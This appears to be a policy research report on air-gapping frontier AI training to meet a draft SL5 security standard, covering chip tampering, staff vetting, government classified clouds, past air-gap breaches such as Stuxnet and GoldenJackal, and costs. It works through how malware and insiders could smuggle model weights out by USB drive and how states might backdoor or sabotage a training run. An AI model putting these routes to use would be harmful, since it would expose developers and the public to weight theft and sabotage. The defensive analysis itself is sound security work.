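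Staff then inspect new hardware for counterfeits and signs of tampering, and may use X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests on critical parts. They also test a sample of the accelerators before accepting a delivery. They try to read protected memory from the host, confirm that attestation works and check that the chip rejects unsigned software.

Checking a sample works better against widespread tampering than against a few altered chips. If an attacker has changed 1 in 1,000 chips in a large delivery, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is

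1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 10% for 100 chips and 95% for 3,000. Even if the sample includes an altered chip, the inspectors still have to recognise it. The functional tests probably won't reveal it, because a good backdoor leaves the normal security features working until someone triggers it. A backdoor in the design would be in every chip, so comparing chips wouldn't reveal it either.

A company therefore has to trust its chip manufacturer heavily. The draft tries to make this trust more reasonable by extending staff screening to outside developers of critical hardware, who would be given sensitivity levels like the company's own employees. Most customers would struggle to impose this on a manufacturer the size of Nvidia, though several AI companies with the same demands would have a better chance.

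The US government runs a Trusted Foundry programme for secure chip production, but private companies can use it only as government contractors. Thiergart and colleagues think it could be useful for some components.

New chip security features also take years to develop, and they have to be in the design before the manufacturer sends it to the factory. AI companies therefore have to tell the manufacturer what they need while engineers are still working out the chip's architecture, and put those requirements into their purchase contracts. A company that asks only once the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so manufacturers would have to be designing suitable chips already.

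### Five sensitivity levels for staff

The draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on access to covered models and critical infrastructure. eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* sets three levels for US government national security posts, based on how much damage the holder could do. The company's scale has more levels partly because it also covers ordinary corporate jobs.

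| Level | Access and vetting | Monitoring and obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary corporate access; baseline checks | Periodic criminal record checks and account audits; confidentiality agreement |
| SenL-2 | More than baseline access | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | More sensitive access | Closer monitoring; reports on foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and with references | Closer monitoring; notice of travel; rules on two-person approval |
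| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights; interviews as for SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems; special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

Employees at every level fill in what the draft calls a "Private SF-86". The SF-86 is the long questionnaire people complete for a government clearance. The private version has a similar structure, but the company can check the answers only against sources a private employer may legally use.

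The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and also after a promotion to a higher level or a warning sign. Even the shorter interval is more than twice the six months that RAND expects at SL3 for employees with access to the weights. The continuous monitoring may make up for the longer interval, since it can detect changes in behaviour between screenings. But it mostly covers what people do at work, so it may miss a new debt or relationship.

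### Two people in every red zone

Only people at SenL-5 may enter a red zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and the manufacturer's technicians, needs a SenL-5 employee with them throughout the visit, and the company logs everything they do.

The rule makes theft by a single employee much harder. Suppose again that each of 50 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of helping a thief. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 5%, but the chance that at least two do is about 0.1%. These figures assume the cases are independent, but a spy who recruits one employee may ask that person to suggest a second, so the real benefit is probably smaller. The company can make collusion harder by regularly changing who works with whom.

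When staff work in pairs for security, the second person needs enough technical knowledge to follow what the first is doing, which makes these shifts harder to staff. A colleague who doesn't understand the work is unlikely to notice if a technician installs a different part from the one on the order.

The rule as written seems too strict for a large company. Red zones include the offices where researchers use the isolated network, so every researcher there would need either a permanent escort or SenL-5, which is meant for custodians of the weights. Thousands of racks also need frequent repairs, so the data centre would need many SenL-5 technicians or escorts. This would conflict with RAND's advice to give few people access to the weights, unless the company strictly separates permission to enter the building from permission to read the files.

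The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which appears to be a later version of the screening rule, is more flexible. It refers to people with unescorted access to weight enclaves, not to red zones in general, and requires vetting in proportion to that access. If the final standard adopts this approach throughout, researchers in an ordinary red-zone office could be vetted to a lower level.

### Can a company vet its staff without the state?

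A government investigation can go much deeper than a company's. Gekker and colleagues say it can cover financial stability, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, patterns of mental health treatment, employment history and social media. Applicants give fingerprints and may have to take a polygraph test, and false statements can have legal consequences. A company can ask about many of the same things, but it usually can't find out whether an intelligence service already knows that an applicant's friend works for a foreign government. An applicant who lies to a company mainly risks losing the job. Under the US government's definition, which RAND quotes, vetting continues throughout a person's federal service.

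Gekker and colleagues give two examples of the threat. North Korean operatives have got IT jobs at US companies with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures, sometimes using rooms full of laptops in the US to appear to work there. A former Google engineer was convicted of taking thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to help China. A company can largely deal with the first problem by meeting applicants in person and checking their documents, and remote impostors would have no access to an isolated network that people can use only from a guarded room. The second problem is harder because the engineer was a real employee, and a check at hiring can't reveal what someone decides to do years later.

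Privacy law also limits how a company can monitor its staff. Thiergart and colleagues name Illinois and California, where several of the leading AI companies are based, as states where the planned monitoring may not be feasible. They haven't worked out how to screen foreign citizens or staff in other countries to the same standard. AI companies recruit researchers from all over the world, so they would lose a lot of talent by excluding everyone with a foreign background, and foreign governments could still recruit Americans.

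The government could help companies vet their staff. A company with classified contracts can get government clearances for the employees who need them, but training a commercial model isn't necessarily classified work, so a new law might be needed to extend clearances to the people who do it. Gekker and colleagues also suggest a smaller step, in which the government runs selected checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a formal clearance. This seems the most practical option for an early start because it gives companies the information they lack most and leaves the rest of the vetting to them.

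The SL5 Task Force's later wording leaves open both a formal government partnership and the company's own system of sensitivity levels. A partnership gives the strongest assurance but may depend on new legal powers. The company can start its own system without the government, though it would work much better if agencies shared information.

Gekker and colleagues go further and argue that companies can't reach SL5 without the state. They cite secure sites, counterintelligence support and vetting, and estimate that it would take at least five years. A company that started in 2026 would therefore reach SL5 in 2031 at the earliest, two or three years after the SL5 Task Force's target. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that the company could benefit from the public-private partnerships they recommend. Their argument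 is still convincing for counterintelligence, which a private company has no legal power to conduct on its own. It is weaker for buildings, because a company can build a shielded data centre to published rules and needs only an independent inspection.

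## What do existing air-gapped networks show?

Governments already run finished AI models on air-gapped clouds, but nobody is known to have trained a frontier model on one. The known breaches show that states can get malicious code into isolated networks, usually on USB drives, and that victims may take years to notice. The attackers damaged equipment or tried to steal documents, which are much smaller than model weights. These breaches are therefore clearer evidence of the risk of sabotage than of the risk that outsiders will steal weights. They offer less reassurance about theft by employees, because a pocket-sized drive can hold a whole model.

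### The government clouds

Amazon describes its first Top Secret region, which opened in 2014, as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. Amazon has since added a second Top Secret region and two regions for Secret data. Microsoft opened a Top Secret cloud in 2021. *Top Secret Azure Cloud for Feds* (Waters, 2021) reports that Microsoft's government clouds have separate data centres and fibre, and that all their staff are US citizens.

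Google's product can run in the customer's own building and needs no connection to Google. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced that the product was approved for work at both levels.

Isolated clouds can serve many sites. MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data* describes one that the US nuclear weapons agency built with Amazon to link its scattered laboratories, plants and production sites. The outer network in the draft SL5 standard would connect distant offices and data centres in a similar way.

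Private companies can use some of this infrastructure too. MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives* reports that Amazon opened its Secret regions to defence contractors in June 2026. But an AI company couldn't simply rent space there to train a commercial model, because the service is for classified work by organisations in the government's industrial security programme.

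### Which models run on them, and how updates get in

Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud in May 2024. A Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet (Manson, 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*). The project took 18 months and included rebuilding an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the model once intelligence agencies had tested and accredited it.

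That approval took until early 2025, judging by *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025). By then GPT-4 was almost two years old. The process has since become much faster. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) appeared in January, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 to the public. But a guide by Sanfilippo (2024), updated in August 2026, still listed GPT-5.2 as the recent addition to the classified clouds, although OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6.

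Google announced in April 2025 that its Gemini models would be available on its isolated product, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported their arrival that August. In May 2026, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, agreed to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Edwards (2026).

Customers can also replace one company's model with another's. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon began to remove the company's models from its classified systems. Emil Michael, the department's head of research, said in September that about 90% of the work had moved off them (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had an interest in making the change sound easy, but the figure suggests that replacing a model on these networks takes months rather than years.

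Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* instructs staff to download software updates on a connected computer and carry them across on an external hard drive or thumb drive. On the other side, staff compare each file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the expected value. If the two match, the file has not changed on the way, provided the expected value came from a trustworthy source. It is less clear how Amazon and Microsoft bring software into their clouds.

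### Why these clouds are a limited precedent

The air gap around a government cloud is meant to protect the government's data. Developers also sell most of the models on these clouds to the public, so other copies of the weights are on servers connected to the internet. A thief who wanted GPT-5.2 would have had little reason to start with Microsoft's Top Secret cloud. Even if nobody has ever stolen weights from one of these clouds, that is only weak evidence that an air gap would protect a secret model.

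The models also don't change while people use them. Microsoft's GPT-4 could read secret files but not learn from them, so that it couldn't later reveal their contents to someone else. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) recommends a similar approach for Gemini, in which the system looks up a customer's documents and gives them to the model along with a question instead of retraining it. The weights therefore go in once and stay there. A training network, by contrast, needs a steady supply of new data and research code, and someone eventually has to move the finished model elsewhere.

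Some training on isolated systems is possible, and more is planned. Microsoft's classified clouds include general tools for training models. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that US agencies can train Nvidia's open models on their own data in air-gapped environments and keep the resulting weights. Adapting an already trained model this way takes far less computing than building one from scratch.

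In March 2026, The Decoder reported that the Pentagon was planning secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models in its classified systems could read such data but weren't trained on it. The Pentagon planned to start with a test on unclassified material. If it was still planning this in 2026, it probably hadn't trained a frontier model behind an air gap, though a secret programme elsewhere could have.

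Government clouds may soon be large enough for frontier training. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for US government customers, but in June 2026 it still described this capacity as a goal. The total includes regions for unclassified work, which aren't air-gapped, and many agencies will share the capacity. Google says its product scales to hundreds of racks, while the example 300-megawatt training centre has about 2,300.

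The closest existing machine to an air-gapped AI cluster may be El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built for classified nuclear weapons simulations. It has more than 44,000 accelerators and uses about 30 megawatts. El Capitan shows that engineers can operate a very large cluster for classified work, but its users don't rewrite their software as often as AI researchers do.

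Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos will run AI systems in data centres accredited as SCIFs. Some data centres can evidently be built securely, though perhaps not yet one the size of a frontier training site.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet was a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium. The computers that controlled the centrifuges weren't connected to the internet, so the program probably came in on a USB drive or a contractor's computer. It changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute the attack to the United States and Israel,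 but neither has officially confirmed this.

The main version of Stuxnet began to spread in June 2009. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered it a year later on a customer's computers, after it had spread beyond the plant. By the end of 2010, Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaws that Stuxnet used. In 2013 the security company Symantec reported an earlier version, in circulation since at least 2007. Iran replaced the broken machines and continued to enrich uranium.

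Natanz is the most worrying precedent for a training cluster. Engineers judge a training run by its progress figures and test scores, so a program that changed the model without affecting those figures could go unnoticed until the model was in use. If nobody knows when the sabotage began, repairing a model is also harder than replacing a centrifuge.

### Agent.btz and the US military

In 2008 a program called Agent.btz infected both unclassified and classified networks of the US military. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed two years later that the infection started when someone plugged a flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Antivirus companies had seen the program by June 2008, but the NSA didn't notice it on a classified network until October. WeLiveSecurity (2021), the news site of the security company ESET, notes that some experts attribute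 Agent.btz to the hacking group Turla, while others aren't convinced.

The separation from the internet still gave some protection. The program tried to contact its controllers from inside the classified network, which is how the NSA found it, but it couldn't reach them directly. Stolen files would have had to leave on another drive, and it isn't publicly known whether any did.

The military banned flash drives in November 2008 and took about 14 months to clean its networks. The incident also helped persuade the government to set up US Cyber Command. The clean-up may be the most useful lesson for an AI company, because a training cluster that had to stop for even a few weeks while staff checked every machine would lose a lot of valuable computing time.

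### GoldenJackal in Belarus and the European Union

GoldenJackal is a hacking group that spies on governments and diplomats. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes attacks on isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019 or earlier. Between May 2022 and March 2024, the group used a second set of tools against a government organisation in an EU country.

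In both cases the attackers used a USB drive that moved between connected and isolated computers. On the connected computers, one of the group's programs took files from the drive and sent them to the attackers. According to SecurityWeek, ESET didn't find the program that copied files from the isolated computer onto the drive, but inferred that one existed.

The Russian security company Kaspersky first publicly described the group in May 2023. The attack on the embassy's isolated machines came to light only when ESET studied the tools from the later attack, according to Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe*. ESET published its findings in October 2024, more than five years after the embassy attack. The victims remain unnamed, so outsiders can't tell what they changed afterwards.

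### Seventeen kinds of malware built for air gaps

WeLiveSecurity's 2021 article summarises the ESET study that RAND cites. The study compares all 17 publicly known malware frameworks (sets of programs that work together) for attacking air-gapped networks. Four of them came to light in the first half of 2020, and the earliest was about 15 years older.

All 17 were for spying, and at least one could also carry out sabotage. They all attacked Windows computers and moved data in or out on USB drives. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut or autorun files on those drives to infect the first isolated machine or spread to others.

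Most of these attacks used what ESET calls connected frameworks. The attackers first infected a computer with internet access and waited for someone to carry a drive from it to the isolated network, so they never had to go near the building. In rarer cases, the attackers used no connected computer, and the evidence suggests that someone on site helped them.

About half of the programs could only send information out, so the attackers couldn't give them new instructions and had to decide in advance which files to look for. This is a real handicap for a spy who doesn't know the network, but much less of one for a saboteur who knows exactly what to damage or a thief looking for a single encryption key.

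The study can't show how often air gaps fail, since it counts only publicly reported attacks. Security companies usually find new malware through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and isolated computers don't send any. ESET points out that several of the frameworks were active for many years before anyone exposed them. There are also no figures on failed attempts.

It is only slightly reassuring that these programs target Windows. They wouldn't work on AI training clusters, which mostly run Linux, but the attackers wrote them for Windows because their targets used it. A state that wanted to attack a training cluster would write different programs. Staff computers on the isolated network might also run Windows.

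Researchers have sent data out of isolated computers in laboratories through sound, light and radio emissions, mostly at between one and a few thousand bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, sending the half-terabyte version of Mistral Large 4 would take about 133 years. ESET found no confirmed real-world attack that used such a method. It recommends that defenders first deal with the routes attackers have used, which for most organisations means controlling USB drives before paying for TEMPEST shielding.

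### Sabotage needs little data, theft needs a lot

The largest item in this table is about 66 billion times the size of the smallest.

| What crosses the air gap | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes |
| Stuxnet | 0.5 megabytes |
| The US diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning copied | 1.6 gigabytes |
| Mistral Large 4, compressed 16-fold | 131 gigabytes |
| Mistral Large 4 at four bits per parameter | 525 gigabytes |
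| Mistral Large 4 at two bytes per parameter | 2.1 terabytes |

The full weights are about four million times the size of Stuxnet, which was about half a megabyte. Any network that accepts software updates and training data will regularly take in much larger files than that, so a limit on incoming data can't keep out a program like Stuxnet. The company has to inspect what comes in, which is also the hardest part of the draft SL5 standard.

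Spies who steal documents or encryption keys don't need much capacity either, and the past breaches are directly relevant to this kind of theft. An AI company's research methods would fit on any of the USB drives in these cases. The breaches are much less relevant to the theft of model weights, since none of the known attackers is reported to have moved anything that large.

But the attackers in ESET's study used removable drives, which have become much larger since the first attacks. Suppose an employee regularly carries a drive between the isolated network and an infected outside computer, and malware can hide 16 gigabytes of stolen data on it each time without anyone noticing. At one trip a week, the four-bit version of Large 4 would take 33 trips, or about eight months, and the 16-fold compressed version would take nine trips, or about two months. The malware would also have to reach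 the weights and avoid detection the whole time. This would be hard but possible, unlike sending the weights by sound.

A company can close most of this route by letting drives travel in only one direction. If a drive that has been inside never returns to a connected computer, malware can still get in but can't use the drive to carry data out. This costs little for software updates, which fit on inexpensive drives. Finished weights and approved research results still have to leave, so the drives that carry them need much stricter handling.

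### An employee with a disk

The size of the weights is little protection against an employee who has access to them and can connect a blank drive. An ordinary portable solid-state drive can write 400 megabytes a second, fast enough to copy the four-bit version in about 22 minutes and the full version in about an hour and a half.

Employees have taken large amounts of data from classified US networks. Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents in 2009 and 2010, partly on rewritable CDs. The military had banned flash drives after Agent.btz, but the ban didn't prevent copying to CDs. The leak came to light because Manning told an acquaintance about it online, not through a monitoring system.

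Harold Martin, a contractor at the NSA, took material home for about 20 years. US prosecutors said in 2016 that investigators had seized at least 50 terabytes of digital data from him, nearly 24 times the size of the full Large 4 weights. Some of it may not have been classified, and nobody has shown that he gave any of it to a foreign government. But he took secret files out of some of the best-guarded offices in the country and went unnoticed for most of his career.

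These two cases are stronger evidence about weight theft than Stuxnet or GoldenJackal, because the thieves were already inside and had few limits on how much they could carry. Neither thief faced all the rules in the draft SL5 standard, which would keep the weights in enclaves, encrypt them outside the accelerators and require a second person in the room. An air gap without such rules could leave a company's weights open to the same kind of theft. The company's staff computers should be physically unable to write to any removable media, and nobody should carry a disk out alone.

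## What would air gapping cost AI companies, and who thinks it worth the price?

No AI company appears to have published an estimate of what a full air gap would cost it. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, but companies may worry more about slower research, because competitors who stay connected would gain on them. Supporters such as Nevo and the SL5 Task Force therefore want companies to prepare for isolation now and switch to it only when a model is valuable enough to justify the loss of speed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that it would be worthwhile for one company to do this alone.

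### Buildings, chips and duplicate systems

Nevo's figure is for government-owned facilities, built jointly with AI companies, chip manufacturers and cloud providers. It doesn't show how much of the money would go on security, since a frontier data centre costs billions even without shielding or guards.

The cost of lost computing time is easier to estimate. Suppose the 300-megawatt centre has 72 accelerators in each of its 2,300 racks, and an hour of work on one accelerator is worth $2. Shutting the centre down for a day would then cost about $8 million. If encryption and other protections permanently slowed the chips by 10%, the company would lose about $290 million worth of computing a year. Using AI agents to run attack tests looks cheap in comparison. OpenAI used hundreds of billions of tokens to test its training environment. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 500 billion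 would cost $5 million.

An air-gapped company also has to run many things twice. Researchers need a second computer, and the isolated network needs its own software repositories, monitoring team and technical support. A contributor to *OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, a hobbyist forum discussion, points out that AI companies normally test models on cloud-style systems that separate jobs only by software, and that a physical break fits badly with how these systems allocate machines. A forum post is weak evidence about any particular company, but the reasoning applies to any shared cluster. Chips behind an air gap can't help serve customers at busy times, and idle customer servers can't speed up an isolated training run.

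### Slower research

In a post that appears in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer writes that training runs need access to many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test the environments in which models train. Reviewing 2,000 such changes a week would require 25 full-time reviewers if each review took half an hour, and 500 if each took ten hours. The draft SL5 standard avoids much of this work by letting researchers try out code on the outer network before anyone reviews it for a weight enclave.

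Staff would also lose direct access to web search, outside AI assistants and suppliers' remote support. An AI company can replace some of this by running its own models as assistants inside the network, though these models take up chips that could do other work. The most important unknown is how much research would slow down. Anthropic has begun to measure the loss of productivity in prototype isolated environments.

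Adler told Fortune in October 2026 that if a company cut its data centres off from the internet, its researchers would in effect have to work inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He wasn't convinced that the safety benefits justified so much overhead for a company acting alone. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's decision later that month to train without live internet access. But OpenAI removed its models' web access without moving its researchers, so the decision doesn't show that Adler was wrong about an air gap.

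His claim about Iowa depends on whether encrypted long-distance links are secure enough for researchers to work from a distant office. If they aren't, the researchers have to move, and Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that getting leading engineers to move to a data centre in the desert would be extremely hard.

Thiergart also thinks three government personnel practices won't work for AI companies. US clearances take too long. Requiring citizenship would exclude a very high proportion of technical staff, including some in critical positions whom the companies can't replace. She bases this on her own contacts with the companies, not on published employment data. Dividing up knowledge as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. She prefers a new vetting system open to anyone who wants to work for the American side and can pass it. Such a system would have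 to be faster and more permissive than a clearance, which makes it harder to keep spies out.

### When the delay costs more than a theft

A company that slows itself down loses some of its lead over its rivals, while a company that stays connected may lose all of it to a thief. A simple model can compare the two. Suppose a company is *L* months ahead of a rival, isolation slows its research by a fraction *s*, and it stays isolated for *T* months. Suppose also that the rival has a chance *p* of stealing the weights, and catches up completely if it succeeds. The lead that the company can expect to have left is

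(1 − p) × (L − sT)

The table uses a year of isolation and assumes, purely for illustration, that isolation cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 20%.

| Lead at the start | Slowdown | Expected lead without isolation | Expected lead with isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20% | 6.0 months | 7.7 months |
| 6 months | 10% | 3.0 months | 3.8 months |
| 6 months | 20% | 3.0 months | 2.9 months |
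| 3 months | 10% | 1.5 months | 1.4 months |
| 3 months | 20% | 1.5 months | 0.5 months |

Isolation helps a company that has a long lead and would be slowed only a little, but it hurts one whose rivals are close behind. The model probably overestimates the damage from theft, because a thief also needs chips and may not know how to build the next AI system. It also leaves out everything that doesn't affect the company's competitive position.

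Nevo considers that omission a central problem. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a company's model to use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime, so the company has too little reason to pay for protection that the rest of the country needs. Nevo's other reason for thinking the market won't produce enough security is that companies in close competition can't afford to spend heavily on it unless their rivals do too.

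### Preparing for SL5 without switching to it

The SL5 Task Force wants US AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, and aims to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. Companies would avoid most of the slowdown in research until then. This makes sense if a model's value to a foreign state rises steeply as the model approaches the ability to automate AI research, because most of the danger would then come late.

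The option still isn't cheap. A company can't put up a shielded building or get a new kind of chip in six months, so it has to pay for most of the construction and hardware in advance. The savings come mainly from avoiding lost productivity.

Six months is also a long time if AI research is speeding up. A state that notices the preparations has a strong reason to steal the weights before the company finishes, and air gapping afterwards won't undo the theft. The company should therefore decide in advance which capability will trigger the switch, and start once it expects to reach that capability rather than waiting for tests to confirm that it has.

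Nevo also favours creating the option first and argues that this doesn't in itself slow AI progress. His proposal is a national sprint of two to three years, coordinated by the White House National Security Council and its Office of Science and Technology Policy. The main parts are:

- **Software:** Government specialists would help companies audit their code, which can run to billions of lines. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs and prove them correct.
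- **Hardware:** The government would share some of its own technology against tampering, which it has sometimes kept from industry. It would also map the supply chain and might stockpile critical AI parts, much as it stockpiles oil.
- **Staff:** Agencies would design screening for people with sensitive access. This may require exceptions to employment law, for which Nevo cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.
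- **Buildings:** After a feasibility study, the Defense or Energy Department would fund small pilot sites that only run trained models. Full-scale data centres would follow, owned by the government and operated with private partners, like the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The pilot sites could also house a model in an emergency, if a company realised only after training it how important it was to protect. Nevo thinks each measure would be useful even without the rest, so the plan could still help if only part of it were carried out. The expensive part, a highly secure AI data centre, depends most on the government, and he considers it unlikely without government support.

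### Can one company go first?

Adler and Nevo disagree less than it seems. Adler doubts that isolation is worthwhile for a company acting alone, and Nevo wants the government involved largely because he expects such a company to lose ground to competitors. Nevo's plan would put less of the burden on the first company to switch, though companies would still do research more slowly afterwards.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each took safety measures without waiting for other companies. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic restricted internet access in its evaluations two weeks before OpenAI announced its own change. But both companies had just had embarrassing incidents, and the measures cost far less than a permanent air gap would. When OpenAI announced its pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to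 start building tools to coordinate such pacing "across labs and across countries", Fortune reported.

If another company air gapped its AI development first, Anthropic might follow, since it has promised to try to match a competitor's better protection if the cost is similar or lower. But that promise doesn't bind other companies, and an air gap may well cost too much for the promise to apply.

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, wants AI companies to work more like airlines and nuclear plants, with several layers of safeguards so that one human error doesn't cause a disaster. His argument, reported in The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, is about careful engineering in general, not air gaps specifically. But airlines and nuclear plants can afford expensive safeguards partly because regulators impose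 them on every operator, so nobody gains an advantage by leaving them out. A binding rule for all US developers would similarly remove most of the disadvantage that safeguards create against US competitors, but not against foreign developers the rule doesn't cover.

### Isolating only the most sensitive work

A company can lose much less research capacity by isolating fewer people. If it has 2,000 researchers and isolation slows each of them by 20%, it loses a fifth of its capacity. If only 50 of them have to work behind the air gap, which is the number RAND suggests for isolated access at SL3, it loses 0.5%. The loss would be higher if the other 1,950 often had to wait for those 50, but it should still be much smaller than if the whole company were isolated.

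Partial isolation already looks affordable for containment. OpenAI considers live internet access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", according to Engadget. It had to stop frontier training for 11 days to strengthen its offline environment and continues to pay for attack tests, but it kept its researchers and most of its systems connected. Isolation could still make the models worse. Infocom, a Greek technology site, points out that it's uncertain whether stored and simulated pages will work as well for training as free access to the web.

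Partial isolation can also protect the weights well if the company keeps its newest unreleased model entirely behind the air gap. Older models are already on customer-facing servers, so isolating their research copies would add little protection.

A small isolated network protects research methods less well than it protects model weights, because researchers on the connected network need to know many of those methods. A rival with enough chips could use stolen methods to train a similar model without access to the weights. Sabotage is also possible, since code from the connected network eventually runs on the isolated one. A company can therefore get most of the benefit from a small isolated network if it mainly fears the theft of one model, but not if it fears the loss of its whole research programme.

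### What if rivals catch up within months?

If an equally capable open model appears, anyone can download it, and keeping the secret model's weights from criminals or terrorists no longer achieves much. A foreign developer with nearly the same capability also gains less from stealing the weights. In the table, isolation does worst when the lead is only three months.

AI companies' lead over open models is hard to measure from outside. Comparisons between published models leave out systems that companies use only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2, so the gap between open models and a company's best model may be larger than it appears from public scores. Developers of open models may also be holding back better ones.

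A short lead over rivals also makes a model's weights easier to protect. If a rival will match the model in six months anyway, the company only has to keep the weights safe for about that long, because stealing them later would give the rival little advantage. Security that a state would eventually defeat may be enough for those six months.

Thiergart argues that security would still matter if China caught up, or even moved slightly ahead, because each side would then have a strong incentive to sabotage the other. She expects progress to accelerate once AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. A company that loses days, weeks or months to sabotage at that point might never catch up, although she says nobody knows how much delay would be too much. Slow, hidden sabotage could also waste a lot of computing power before anyone noticed. Other states that are good at hacking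 might have their own reasons to attack.

The risk of sabotage is a good reason to protect a training run even when the finished weights wouldn't be worth stealing. The claim that a short delay could leave a developer permanently behind is much more speculative, because it depends on research accelerating so quickly that a small lead keeps growing. An air gap also wouldn't fully prevent sabotage, since attackers could still poison the training data or recruit an employee.

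### If no security can keep a state out

Some of the experts RAND interviewed believed that nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A practical version of this objection is that companies would refuse any measures strong enough to work, because these would nearly stop their research, and would instead adopt weaker ones and describe them as equivalent. On this view, the money is better spent preparing for the aftermath of the theft.

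A security standard could be diluted, and independent testing is the best protection against that. But preparing for a model's theft is compatible with trying to delay it. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could fix flaws in critical software. That head start depended on attackers not having the model yet, so each extra month of security gives defenders more time for such repairs.

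Thiergart similarly claims only that companies can make attacks much more expensive and gain time. This is a more defensible case for an air gap than a promise to keep states out for good. But an air gap is very costly, so it needs to gain companies a useful amount of time, and nobody has shown how many months it would add.

### Secrecy and concentrated power

Strong isolation also has a downside for people outside the company. In the main use case for the draft SL5 standard, a company keeps its best models for its own research and may sell the public only weaker ones. The public could then know very little about the most powerful systems, and a small group of executives or officials could decide alone how to use them.

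Air gapping would also make independent scrutiny harder. Outside reviewers like METR and Redwood Research, who found new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems in 2026, would need an escort or a high internal clearance from the company they were checking. The company could refuse to give them either. Staff who saw something dangerous might also find it harder to show evidence to anyone outside.

Government ownership wouldn't solve this problem. Under Nevo's plan, the state would own the buildings where the strongest models run. RAND already considers it much harder to protect a company from its own government than from foreign spies. A government that controls access to those buildings could cut off the company or use the models without public oversight.

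These are good reasons to insist on outside access, but not to leave the weights easy to steal. A thief is more likely to give a model to a foreign state or a criminal group than to the public. A company could keep the weights secure and still publish what its internal models can do, give independent evaluators a right of entry that it can't withdraw, and let staff report dangers to an outside body. The objection is stronger against extreme secrecy about research methods, since outsiders may need to understand how a company trained a model to judge whether it's safe.

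### What governments have done and could do

The main US government initiative of autumn 2026 left security to the companies. At the White House on 29 September, leading AI executives committed to self-regulation, including internal controls and outside analysts. The Straits Times reports that President Trump strongly opposes government regulation of AI. Its account of the commitments does not mention security levels, air gaps or public money for secure data centres. UNN reports that Democrats are calling for stricter regulation.

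The outside analysts could still help if they test how well companies protect their weights. If they only check whether a company follows its own procedures, they will add little to the reviews Anthropic already arranges.

The government has given the draft SL5 standard some attention through NIST's workshop, and defence contractors can now use isolated commercial clouds for classified work. Neither involves paying or requiring an AI company to isolate the training of a commercial model.

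Thiergart suggests that the government could reward companies for reaching SL4 or SL5 with cheaper power, exemptions from building regulations or direct funding. A 300-megawatt data centre uses about 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year, so a discount of $10 per megawatt-hour would save it $26 million a year, which is very little compared with tens of billions in construction costs. An exemption that let the same centre open a month earlier would give the company about $240 million worth of extra computing, at the assumed $2 per accelerator-hour. Faster permits are therefore probably a better incentive than cheaper power if the government wants to influence companies without spending much.

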